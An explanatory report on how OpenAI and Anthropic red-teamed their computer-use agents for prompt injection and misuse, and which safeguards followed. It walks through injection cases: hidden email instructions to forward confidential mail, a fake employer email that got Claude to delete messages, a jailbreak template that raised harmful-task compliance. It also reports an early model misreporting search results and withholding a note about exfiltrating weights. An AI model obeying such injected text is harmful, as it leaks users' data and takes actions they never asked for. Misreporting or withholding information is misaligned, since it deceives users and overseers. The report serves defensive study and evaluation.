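# Safeguards added to computer-use agents after pre-release testing for prompt injection and misuse

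## What computer-use agents do and how they can be misdirected

A computer-use agent is an AI model that views a screen or web page and carries out tasks by clicking, typing and navigating. People use these agents for chores such as ordering groceries, booking a restaurant, filing expenses or answering email. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both released several since October 2024.

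A reader can disregard a chatbot's bad answer, but a computer-use agent may have already sent an email by the time the user notices a mistake. Both companies therefore red-teamed their agents before release, meaning that testers deliberately tried to make them fail. Both also published results, OpenAI mostly in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The safeguards include training agents to resist hostile text, detectors that look for such text, confirmations before consequential actions, a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, refusals of some tasks, blocked sites and limits on sending data out.

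### The agent's loop

The model does not operate the computer directly. It takes in text and pictures and puts out descriptions of actions, and a separate program turns those descriptions into mouse movements and key presses. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's models, sets out the cycle in five steps:

1. The program sends the user's task to the model in plain language and makes the computer tool available to it.
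2. The model replies with one or more actions: a click at a certain point, some text to type, a request for a screenshot.
3. The program runs those actions, in order, in a browser or on a virtual machine.
4. The program captures the new state of the screen and sends the picture back.
5. The model replies with further actions, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains none.

Anthropic explained in *Developing a computer use model* that Claude works out where to click by counting pixels across and down a screenshot. It also explained that Claude receives a series of still images rather than a video, so it can miss a notification that appears only briefly. Some agents also read a web page's text directly, which is faster than using screenshots but brings in text that a person looking at the page might never notice.

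After each screenshot, the model reasons in writing about what to do next. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the Operator product, this reasoning considers current and past screenshots and actions. Something the agent read ten steps ago can therefore still affect what it does now.

Newer versions of the loop let the model request several actions in a single reply. This saves time, but it also lets an agent fill in a form and submit it within one turn. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, therefore advises anyone who wants a human to approve consequential actions to put the check before each action, not before each reply.

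### Why a stranger's text reaches the model

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives an example of how an agent can be misdirected. A user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor enquiry but contains instructions, invisible to the user, to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies.

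The model first receives the user's request. It then opens the inbox and the vendor's email, and the program returns the contents of each. The model's context, the accumulated input from which it picks its next action, now holds requests from both the user and a stranger, and both arrived as material for the model to read. If the model acts on the stranger's request, the program forwards the messages just as it would perform any other click. The mail service registers an ordinary action from a signed-in account.

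In Anthropic's developer interface, the program sends each screenshot to the model in a "user" message, the same type that carries the person's own instructions. The program marks the screenshot as a tool result, which gives the model a clue to where it came from. But the mark is only more input, and it does not prevent text in the screenshot from influencing the model's next action. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands found in content even when they conflict with the developer's instructions.

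An agent can't ignore every request in an email and still be useful. When a colleague writes "can we meet on Thursday?", the user wants the agent to respond, even though the request comes from someone else. OpenAI tells developers to treat screenshots, page text, PDFs, emails and chats as untrusted, and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. This rule is sensible because it lets the agent use information from an email without following instructions in it. But the model has to apply the rule afresh to each message, and an attacker will try to make the forbidden action look like part of the job.

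A vague task makes it easier for an attacker to misdirect the agent. If the user has told the agent to go through the inbox and do whatever is necessary, almost any action could seem like part of the task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises users to ask for specific things, but concedes that this guarantees nothing.

### Prompt injection and data exfiltration

The vendor's email is an example of prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, to try to make it act against the user's wishes. OpenAI likens the technique to phishing, except that the scammer tries to fool the model instead of a person. The user is normally the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user writes the adversarial text to try to get past the model's refusals.

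OpenAI has not always defined prompt injection the same way. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) defines it as a scenario in which the model mistakenly follows untrusted instructions, which strictly excludes failed attacks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published six months later, uses the term for the attack itself, whether or not it succeeds. The later usage is more practical because calculating a success rate requires counting failed attacks too.

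A prompt injection can lead an agent to give bad advice, and the user may never find out. OpenAI describes an apartment listing whose hidden text makes the agent recommend it over better ones. An injection can also make the agent take an action on the user's behalf, such as deleting files or making a payment. Data exfiltration gets the most attention. It means sending a user's private data to someone the user did not intend to receive it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to reply to overnight emails, and it ends up sharing bank statements with an attacker.

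An agent can leak private data in less obvious ways than sending an email. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a web form as sending it, even before the form is submitted, and does the same for opening a web address that contains the information. The data may already be in the agent's context, or the attacker may need the agent to fetch it first, and OpenAI tests these two cases separately. An agent may also leak data without an attacker, by filling in a form with a detail that the user never meant to share.

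### Who is at fault

That last case points to a broader division. In the Operator card OpenAI sorts the harms that an agent can do by which party is "misaligned":

- The user asks for something harmful, for instance an order of regulated chemicals.
- The model makes a harmful mistake in the course of a legitimate task. It buys the wrong shoes, or at the severe end it transfers a large sum to the wrong party.
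- The website is hostile, and its contents steer the agent away from what the user asked for.

OpenAI also considered how much harm an action within a task might cause and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Buying the wrong pair of shoes is an annoyance, so Operator may shop but should ask before it pays. OpenAI judged stock trading too risky and barred it altogether.

The division is useful, but its categories overlap. A hostile website does harm only if the model makes the mistake of complying, and the same card introduces prompt injections as the last category of model mistakes. One safeguard can therefore serve against both. If the agent asks the user before sending an email, the user can catch a wrong recipient whether it came from the model's own error or a stranger's instruction. Asking does not stop a user who wants the harmful result, since that user will approve. OpenAI's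 table of mitigations for ChatGPT agent lists confirmations against injections and mistakes but not against harmful requests, for which OpenAI relies on safety training among other measures.

### The products and what they could reach

The damage any of these failures can do depends on what the agent can access, which varies a good deal among the main releases.

- 22 October 2024: Claude computer use. Anthropic opened a public beta to developers, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, pointed out that Anthropic did not host a machine for the model: developers had to provide the computer. The agent could therefore reach a whole desktop, with whatever files, programs and accounts the developer had put there.
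- 23 January 2025: Operator. OpenAI offered it as a research preview to subscribers of its Pro plan in the United States. It worked in a browser only, though OpenAI's own examples include a user's Gmail account.
- 23 May 2025: the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI replaced the underlying model, which it had built on GPT-4o, with one based on its newer o3. The agent still used its own browser, and OpenAI (2025) noted that it had no native access to a terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer) or to a coding environment.
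- 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent. This product absorbed Operator's core functions, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), and went first to the Pro, Plus and Team plans. It had a visual browser, a terminal with limited network access, and "connectors" to outside accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI has since labelled its launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated.
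- 25 August 2025: the Claude for Chrome pilot. The product is an extension for the Chrome browser, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan; all Max subscribers got access on 24 November and the other paid plans on 18 December.
- 2026: the general release of Claude in Chrome. The extension left beta on every paid plan, as Anthropic reported in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. It acts in the user's own browser with the user's existing logins, but it cannot work with files on the computer or with other applications; for those, users need Anthropic's desktop app. It can also now act without asking for approval each time, subject to an automatic check on each action.

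Many people use their browser for email, documents and banking, so an extension that inherits their logins starts out with access to all of these unless something else restricts it, even if it can't control the rest of the desktop. Anthropic says browsing adds to the risk of injection because attackers might put text in any page, advertisement or embedded document, and because the agent can take many kinds of action if an attack succeeds. OpenAI expected injections to have a potentially higher impact in ChatGPT agent than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools available at the same time. For instance, text on a public web page could lead it to a private file in a connected account.

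### How developers measure attacks and safeguards

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a given test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. If testers make 200 attempts and 10 succeed, the rate is 5%.

The rate can change considerably depending on which attempts testers count. Suppose that in 100 of those 200 attempts the agent never opened the page that held the injection. If testers leave these out, the same 10 successes give a rate of 10% instead of 5%. For the general release of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic reported rates for the attacks that reached the model.

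Repeated attempts also make attack success rates harder to interpret. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, changes the attack in response to the defence, and Anthropic gave its automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. If that attacker succeeded exactly once in each of ten environments, its success rate would be 1% per attempt but 100% per environment. OpenAI sometimes reports the share of cases in which the agent ignored the injection, so a higher number is better.

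A safeguard's recall is how often it responds when it should, and a detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If a detector checks 1,000 screens, 20 of which contain an injection, and raises 30 alarms, 18 of them correct, its recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its precision is 18 out of 30, or 60%. It has missed two attacks and interrupted the user twelve times unnecessarily.

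Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the test. If the same detector checks 100,000 screens that still contain only 20 injections, and errs on harmless screens at the same rate as before, it will raise about 1,220 false alarms alongside its 18 correct ones, and its precision will fall to roughly 1.4%. A precision figure from a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm will be correct in everyday browsing, where most pages are presumably harmless.

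OpenAI also uses recall to measure confirmations and refusals. If 50 actions in a test require the user's approval and the agent asks before 46 of them, its recall is 92%. Recall doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

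## How the agents were tested before release and what was found

OpenAI and Anthropic both had people attack their agents before release. OpenAI described who tested Operator and how they worked, but disclosed little of what they found. Anthropic reported how often attacks on its Chrome extension succeeded and described one attack in full, but said hardly anything about the testers. These gaps often make it hard to tell whether a company added a safeguard because a test exposed a weakness or had already planned to include it.

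### Operator

OpenAI first had staff from its safety, security and product teams test a version of the model with no safeguards, either in its training or in the product around it. They looked for risks and had instructions to step in before the model could do any real harm. Starting without safeguards makes sense because a safeguard can hide a weakness in the model. For example, if a confirmation step stops every bad email, testers may never learn how often the model was about to send one.

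OpenAI then added a first set of safeguards based on what the staff had found, and gave outside testers access. They came from twenty countries and spoke two dozen languages between them. The system card credits 48 people by name and two organisations, Scale AI and Lysios. OpenAI asked the testers to get around the safeguards in any way they could, including prompt injections and jailbreaks.

Operator worked on the live internet, so a successful attack could have hurt someone. OpenAI advised the outside testers to avoid tasks that might cause real-world harm, and in some cases the testers built mock websites, databases or emails to demonstrate an attack safely. OpenAI acknowledged that the findings therefore "may not fully capture the worst-case real-world risks". Testers who avoid the most damaging tasks can't learn how the agent handles them, and a mock site may lack the features that make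 a real one difficult for the agent. OpenAI gave this limitation as a reason for releasing Operator to a small group first, so it could monitor real use closely.

The outside testers found what OpenAI called key vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says these led to further safeguards, but it does not list the vulnerabilities or match them to the changes. OpenAI assembled 31 injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model, and it tested its injection detector on attacks from red-teaming sessions. In the card's clearest example of a specific finding leading to a specific change, one session turned up new attacks and OpenAI updated the detector within a day.

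As well as testing for attacks, OpenAI ran the unprotected model on 100 everyday tasks to look for ordinary errors. It cites the error rate in explaining why it relied on confirmations.

OpenAI also tested Operator for severe misuse by adapting two of its existing evaluations to an agent that works through a screen. One measured whether Operator could help with steps in producing biological agents, and the other whether it could acquire money and computing power on its own. Operator completed 1% of the biological tasks, and OpenAI rated the risk as low in both areas.

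The 1% is hard to interpret because OpenAI also published results for three biological tasks that it called representative, and Operator succeeded in 2, 0 and 10 out of ten attempts at them, or 40% overall. OpenAI does not explain why this is so much higher. In the task that Operator completed every time, it had to log in to a DNA supplier's website and reach the page for uploading an order, so it could evidently navigate such a site. It was bad at reading long strings of characters from screenshots, which caused errors in its work with DNA sequences and with the passwords that programs use to identify themselves. This was a limitation of the model, not a safeguard, and the next product had a text terminal, which offers a way around it.

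### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI ran separate red-teaming campaigns to test ChatGPT agent for prompt injection and biological misuse. It published a good deal about the biological tests but very little about the injection ones.

Several organisations that specialise in cybersecurity testing tested for prompt injection, and OpenAI's staff did the same in parallel. They concentrated on injections that could exfiltrate data. OpenAI says the red teaming informed its safeguards and automated tests throughout development, and it built one of those tests from scenarios the red teamers had identified. It did not publish the attacks or the changes it made in response, to avoid helping future attackers.

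OpenAI did not publish the number of attempted and successful attacks, or say which organisations took part and for how long. There is good reason to keep a working attack secret, but those counts would have given away much less. Without these details, outsiders can't judge how hard the testers tried. The testing did not find everything. OpenAI later reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had built an attack on the agent that worked about half the time.

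The biological campaign tested whether a malicious user could extract dangerous information. OpenAI recruited sixteen experienced testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. Each chose a scoring sheet based on a possible route to a weapon and tried to score as high as possible. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 for review, including 25 in which the agent had been needlessly cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either patched the problem before release or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

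Two outside organisations tested the same biological safeguards:

- FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on them over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all of them.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. A universal attack is a single method that works across many harmful requests. The institute did its early work on OpenAI's o3 model with an older set of protections, and the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

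OpenAI says it patched all seven weaknesses that UK AISI found. OpenAI had let UK AISI read the monitoring models' reasoning and the text of the internal policy, which an ordinary attacker could not see. Seven is therefore a poor estimate of how many a member of the public would have found in the same time, but the extra access helped OpenAI find weaknesses sooner.

OpenAI also used the campaign to check whether it could catch abusive accounts. It ran two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process without exempting them. The process flagged every tester active on those days for human review, and the reviewers banned them all. The result is useful because it covers every step from detection to ban, but people who attack a system constantly are presumably easier to detect than someone who occasionally asks a careful question.

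### A mistaken account of the ChatGPT agent tests

The day after the launch, the technology news site VentureBeat published an account that mixed up the two campaigns. It described the 110 submissions, which all came from the biological campaign, as attacks ranging "from prompt injections to biological information extraction attempts". It presented the seven universal attacks as able to compromise any conversation, although UK AISI had found them while testing safeguards against biological misuse. It also credited the sixteen PhDs with the 40 hours that FAR.AI had spent.

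VentureBeat made the same mistake in describing the defences, reporting that a fast classifier flags suspicious content and a slower reasoning model then looks for actual threats. In OpenAI's card, the fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and the reasoning model checks whether the biological content is dangerous. Neither is an injection detector, so their recall figures of 96% and 84% don't measure how often injected web pages are caught.

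VentureBeat also claimed that OpenAI added watch mode, disabled ChatGPT's memory and limited the terminal in response to particular attacks by the red teamers. OpenAI names the risks these measures address but reports no attack that prompted any of them. Watch mode can't have come from these tests, because Operator already had it six months earlier.

ChatGPT agent scored 67% on a test of resisting attacks that make the agent fetch private data and send it out. Its immediate predecessor, the o3 version of Operator, had scored 75%, so ChatGPT agent did worse. VentureBeat listed a rise from 58% to 67% on this test among improvements "after red team discoveries", but the 58% belongs to the original Operator, which ran on a different model, not to ChatGPT agent before its fixes.

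Without the correction, a reader of the article would conclude that OpenAI had faced a known number of injection attacks and addressed them. The number of injection attacks remains unpublished.

OpenAI's testing has changed since then. In July 2026, the company described GPT-Red, an AI model that attacks OpenAI's other models without human help (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Like a human tester, it sends an attack, observes the response and tries a revised version. OpenAI uses such models to find weaknesses before release and to generate attacks while training new models. Attacks found this way can go straight into training, a more direct link between findings and safeguards than any described in the 2025 system cards.

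### Claude's computer use in 2024

Anthropic had released its first computer-use agent three months before Operator. Its trust and safety teams analysed the new models for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic named prompt injection as one of the concerns they identified.

Anthropic responded partly with training. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, quoted in Willison (2024), says that the company built internal test sets of injection attacks and trained the model on adversarial exchanges. But the quoted passage describes the attacker as a malicious user trying to override the developer's instructions. A computer-use agent also has to resist malicious instructions that third parties put in web pages and emails, and training against hostile users may not fully carry over to those attacks.

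The same passage advises developers to run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data, allow only the websites it needs and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. This left much of the protection to developers, but Anthropic's launch post gave no success rate for injections, so they could not judge from it how much protection they needed.

Anthropic's pre-launch evaluations also showed that the tool could be misused to generate and distribute more spam, which the company disclosed almost ten months after the launch in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Unlike a chatbot, a computer-use agent can open a website and send the spam it writes.

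Anthropic says that it responded before launch by developing new methods of detecting misuse, giving itself the option of disabling the tool for accounts that showed signs of it, and adding protections against prompt injection. The first two measures suit the spam problem well, because asking the user for confirmation would not stop a spammer. The injection protections have no obvious connection to spam and more likely address the concern that the trust and safety teams had raised.

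Spam is hard to recognise from a single message, because a promotional email that looks normal on its own may be one of a thousand similar ones sent to strangers. To monitor computer use, Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together for patterns across an account. If a classifier flags a user as possibly trying to generate spam, Anthropic can also add instructions to the model's prompt to steer its response. Anthropic described these methods in 2025 but did not say which were ready for the 2024 launch.

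Anthropic also took some precautions that did not depend on test results. It launched computer use two weeks before a US election and set up monitoring for election-related requests. It also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It took these steps even though it judged that computer use was not yet capable enough to create heightened risks. During training, it had kept the model off the internet for safety reasons.

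Outsiders could easily miss these measures. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, lists the model's protections against harmful actions as "Unknown" and its restrictions on customers and use as "None". The entry understates the safeguards, since Anthropic had mentioned its misuse classifiers at launch, but the launch post gave so little detail that a much fuller entry would have been hard to write.

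### What the US and UK institutes tested

The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, also tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. They shared early findings with Anthropic before the launch.

US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude's safeguards against jailbreaks, but not against prompt injection in computer use. The agents in their evaluations used text tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and did not click through web pages. Nobody planted hostile instructions in a page or email for the model to find. The institutes' involvement is therefore not evidence that Claude could resist instructions injected into a web page.

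In one test of misuse by users, UK AISI gave the model multi-step harmful tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, along with imitation tools for carrying them out. The model complied with 12.9% of the tasks when asked directly, and with 84.4% when the testers wrapped the requests in a simple, reusable template. They had not tuned the template to this version of the model, so a persistent attacker might have done better. But the imitation tools made the tasks easier than they would be in real life.

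A model whose refusals are this easy to overcome needs some protection outside the model, which strengthens the case for Anthropic's account-level measures. However, Anthropic did not connect any safeguard to the institutes' results in its launch post.

### Claude for Chrome

When Anthropic announced the pilot of its Chrome extension in August 2025, it published results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them.

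It isn't entirely clear what the 23.6% represents, because Anthropic describes it in the text as the rate without safety mitigations, but the chart caption refers to a product with only the previous mitigations. Twenty-nine successes out of 123 give 23.6%, but no whole number out of 123 gives 11.2%, so Anthropic presumably ran some cases more than once or counted them differently. The success rate still fell by about half, to below the rate for Anthropic's older computer-use tool.

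Anthropic ran all of these tests in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for approval less often. In the default mode, Claude asks before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. The published rates therefore measure the model and its automatic defences with little help from the user. A user who reads every approval request might well stop some of the attacks that succeeded in testing, but approving everything would give no more protection than autonomous mode.

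In one successful attack, the attacker posed as the user's employer in an email, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. When Claude processed the inbox, it treated the request as legitimate and deleted the user's emails without asking. With the new safeguards, Claude identified the message as a likely phishing attempt and deleted nothing.

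The email made a plausible request that appeared to come from an authority, so a filter that looks only for hidden text would miss an attack like this. The email's claim about confirmation is also a problem, because requiring the model to ask before deleting things gives little protection if a stranger's email can waive the requirement. Anthropic's example doesn't show whether that claim affected the outcome, since Claude might not have asked in autonomous mode anyway.

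Anthropic describes several additions to the extension. It gave Claude new general instructions on handling sensitive data and requests for sensitive actions. It also blocked certain categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated content, though blocking banks would not have protected the inbox. Finally, it had "begun to build and test" classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. Anthropic did not measure the effect of each addition separately, and its description of the classifiers leaves some doubt about how much they contributed to the 11.2%.

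A smaller set of tests covered attacks that exist only in browsers, where an agent may read text in form fields that a person never sees, in a page's address or in the title of its tab. On a "challenge" set of four such attack types, Anthropic's new safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

The zero calls for some caution, partly because Anthropic did not give the number of attempts. Five successes in 14 attempts would produce the 35.7% figure. If there were only 14 attempts, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic had also designed the defences with these kinds of attack in mind, so the result is weak evidence about kinds that its testers had not thought of.

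Willison (2025) criticized the result of the larger test, calling 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubting that it was wise to release such an agent at all without completely reliable protection. No developer has met this strict standard. But his worry is reasonable for an agent that can read email, because an attacker can send the same message to thousands of people and needs only a few successes. However, Anthropic's 11.2% is the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded and doesn't measure the risk of everyday browsing.

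Anthropic agreed that the extension was not ready for everyone, so it kept the pilot small and asked for people whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It said it wanted to get attack success rates much closer to zero before a wider release. It also acknowledged that internal testing could not reproduce the full variety of real browsing, and planned to use attacks found during the pilot to improve the classifiers and train later models.

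The August figures are now out of date. Anthropic later reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, in tests with an adaptive attacker. For the more recent Opus 4.8, it reports a rate below 0.08% on an internal test that combines known effective techniques. Because the tests differ, the fall from 11.2% to below 0.08% doesn't measure the improvement.

### Which safeguards came from the tests

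The table below sorts the main safeguards by the evidence for where they came from. "Documented response" means the company links the safeguard to a finding from its testing or analysis, or to a limit of the testing. "Policy choice" means the company decided on the safeguard in advance, based on possible harm or its existing rules. "Unclear" means the published evidence is not enough to tell where the safeguard came from.

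| Agent | Safeguard | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | First safeguards, before outside testing | Documented response | They followed from the internal exercise, but the system card does not identify them |
| Operator | One-day update to the injection detector | Documented response | A red-teaming session had turned up new attacks |
| Operator | The injection detector itself | Unclear | The card gives its purpose but no finding that led to it |
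| Operator | Training against injections | Unclear | The test scenarios came from earlier failures; the card does not give the source of the training |
| Operator | Confirmations | Policy choice | They came from a ranking of actions by harm and reversibility; the 100-task error test gave further support |
| Operator | Proactive refusals | Policy choice | They came from the same kind of ranking, applied to whole tasks |
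| Operator | Blocked sites | Policy choice | They follow from the company's usage policies |
| Operator | Watch mode | Policy choice | Mistakes could do more harm on sites such as email |
| Operator | Release to a limited group | Documented response | The tests might not have captured the worst case |
| ChatGPT agent | Patches to the biological safeguards | Documented response | Testers found seven universal attacks, among other weaknesses |
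| ChatGPT agent | Injection training and monitors | Unclear | Red teaming informed them, but the company withheld the specific changes |
| ChatGPT agent | Memory switched off; terminal limits | Unclear | The card names a risk but no finding, and the withheld changes might include these |
| ChatGPT agent | Confirmations and watch mode | Policy choice | Operator already had both |
| Claude computer use | Misuse detection; disabling the tool for suspect accounts | Documented response | Pre-launch evaluation found that the tool could increase spam |
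| Claude computer use | Injection protections | Documented response | Internal analysis raised the concern; the launch post gave no attack results |
| Claude computer use | Election-related monitoring | Policy choice | An election was close, although the company saw no heightened risk |
| Claude for Chrome | Defences against browser-specific attacks | Documented response | Dedicated red teaming covered four attack types |
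| Claude for Chrome | New general instructions and classifiers | Unclear | The overall success rate halved, but no published finding accounts for either one |
| Claude for Chrome | Site permissions, confirmations and blocked categories | Policy choice | The company based them on user control and the risk of certain sites |
| Claude for Chrome | Small pilot before wider release | Documented response | Testing had shown vulnerabilities that still needed fixing |

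## Training the model to ignore injected instructions

OpenAI did not say which attacks it used to train Operator against injections, but later accounts from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI explain how a developer can use successful attacks to train a model to resist them. Researchers call this adversarial training. Because it changes the model itself, the protection applies wherever the model is used and needs no extra software. It makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions but can't guarantee that it never will.

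### From a successful attack to a training example

Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models can also read a user's email and act on it, has described the process in the most detail. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, built their training data in three steps:

1. They created a large and varied set of imaginary conversations, in which a user asks for something ordinary and the model retrieves an email, a document or a calendar entry. The conversations included made-up private data for an attacker to steal.
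2. They used automated attackers to generate many thousands of injections that worked on the model, and placed these in the retrieved material.
3. For each successful attack, they produced the reply that the model should have given. To get it, they ran the model with a warning added to its prompt and kept the replies in which the attack failed. They then filtered out any reply that did not carry out the user's original request.

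Google trained Gemini on conversations containing injected instructions, paired with replies that ignored those instructions. Gemini had first given such replies when warned about injections. As Google describes them, the training pairs omit the warning, so the model learns to ignore injected instructions without it.

In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the model act, scores the outcome and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This doesn't require an example of the correct reply. Anthropic trains Claude this way by placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding Claude for recognising malicious instructions and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent. Because the training is simulated, the model can fail repeatedly without doing real harm, such as deleting someone's email.

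OpenAI rewards models both for resisting the attack and for completing the original task. If resisting were all that counted, an agent could succeed by stopping work at the first suspicious sentence, and anyone could then disable it by posting such a sentence. Anthropic mentions only rewarding models for recognizing and refusing injections, though it may well reward them for finishing the task too.

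A model can also apply this training too broadly. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic tested early versions and found two cases in which the model withheld something it had read in a simulated environment. In one, it misreported unfavourable search results about Anthropic's safety efforts. In the other, it failed to mention a note about how to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic believes both were side effects of its measures against prompt injection. This is plausible, because a model that has learned to disregard suspicious text might also stop telling the user about it.

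Anthropic now trains Claude against a library of attacks collected from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train future models and improve the other safeguards. Users of the current model may have to rely on those other safeguards until a model trained against the new attack is released.

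OpenAI has tried to shorten this delay with an automated attacker, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), that targets the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The attacker proposes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. In one successful attack, an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

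OpenAI then trains the agent against attacks, prioritizing those that currently succeed, and has already released one such retrained model to all Atlas users. The automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its more recent automated attacker, at the same time as a diverse group of defending models (Wallace, 2026, *GPT-Red*). As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it considers its most resistant model so far.

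### Operator's 31 scenarios

To measure the effect of its early training, OpenAI tested the model on 31 injection scenarios that had succeeded against previous versions. It chose scenarios that a program could check, and later ran the same test on the o3 version of Operator.

| Version tested | Susceptibility to the injections |
|---|---|
| Operator, no mitigations | 62% |
| Operator, prompting only | 47% |
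| Operator, final model | 23% |
| Operator, o3 version | 20% |

"Prompting" here means giving the model written instructions on how to behave, without retraining it. Prompting lowered the rate by 15 percentage points, and the final model's rate was another 24 points lower. Training probably accounts for most of the 24-point drop, but OpenAI does not say whether the final model also had the written instructions.

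The final model's 23% corresponds to 7 of the 31 scenarios, but the other three figures don't match any whole number of scenarios, so OpenAI presumably ran each scenario more than once and averaged the results. The difference between 23% and 20% is about one scenario. OpenAI trained the o3 version with the same datasets and techniques as its predecessor, so there is little reason to attribute the small improvement to better training.

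The test is a good way to check whether OpenAI had fixed old weaknesses, but its scenarios are not a representative sample of what attackers will try. The 62% therefore does not mean that an untrained agent would obey most injections, and the 23% does not predict how often Operator would fail in use. OpenAI also does not say whether it trained the model on these scenarios or close variants. If it did, a low score would partly reflect the model's familiarity with them.

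OpenAI reviewed the results by hand and judged only one remaining example truly concerning. Its injection detector caught that example, and watch mode also covered it. Manual review makes sense because an automatic check may show that the agent followed a page's instructions but not whether harm would result. But OpenAI did not publish the other failures or its standard for "concerning", so outsiders can't check its judgment.

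The system card describes an injection that OpenAI considered mitigated. A user asked Operator to check email, and one message linked to a survey. Operator told the user that they had sent the email and requested the survey themselves, then asked whether to proceed. It had apparently treated the message as genuine. The question prevented harm, but it would have worked only if the user noticed that something was wrong.

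When OpenAI released the o3 version, it called the detector "the primary layer of defense" and credited the model itself with only some basic resilience.

### ChatGPT agent and irrelevant instructions

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 99.5% of the time in text browser tests on synthetic pages, and 95% of the time in visual browser scenarios that came from red teaming. On the same visual scenarios, the original Operator had scored 82% and its o3 version 89%. These results cover the model's behaviour alone, without the detectors and other safeguards around it.

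The difference between 99.5% and 95% means that the agent failed ten times as often on the visual scenarios. The most likely reason is that OpenAI obtained the two sets of examples differently. Red-teamers look for attacks that work and discard those that don't, whereas a program asked to generate malicious pages may produce many that would never have fooled the model. If OpenAI also used generated pages in training, the synthetic test may have resembled the training data.

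The two tests also used different browsers. An injection may be easier to recognise in plain text than in a screenshot, where the model has to read the words and work out which part of the page they belong to. Because both the source of the examples and the browser changed, it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each mattered. The synthetic set included attempts at data exfiltration, which the agent resisted much less often in separate visual-browser tests. This makes it more likely that the synthetic examples were easy.

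The rise from 82% to 95% on the visual scenarios, which cut the failure rate from 18% to 5%, is more informative because all three models faced the same kind of test. The comparison could still be biased in either direction. ChatGPT agent may have trained on similar attacks from OpenAI's red teaming when the older models had not. But if the testers found the attacks by breaking early versions of ChatGPT agent, the test would focus on that model's weaknesses. OpenAI did not publish the number of scenarios or say which model the testers used to find them.

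The instructions in these tests were also supposed to be irrelevant to the user's task. An agent comparing hotels has a clear reason to ignore a request to change a password. The "mailbox hygiene" email that fooled Claude in Anthropic's Chrome tests was harder to recognise as an injection, because deleting messages is a plausible part of processing an inbox.

### Claude Opus 4.5 in Chrome

Anthropic had been training Claude on adversarial exchanges since at least October 2024. In November 2025 it published results for several models with and without other safeguards.

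The test took place in web environments where an adaptive attacker could insert text into pages that Claude would later view. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques already known to be effective. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, and reported these success rates:

| Model | Model only | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
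|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
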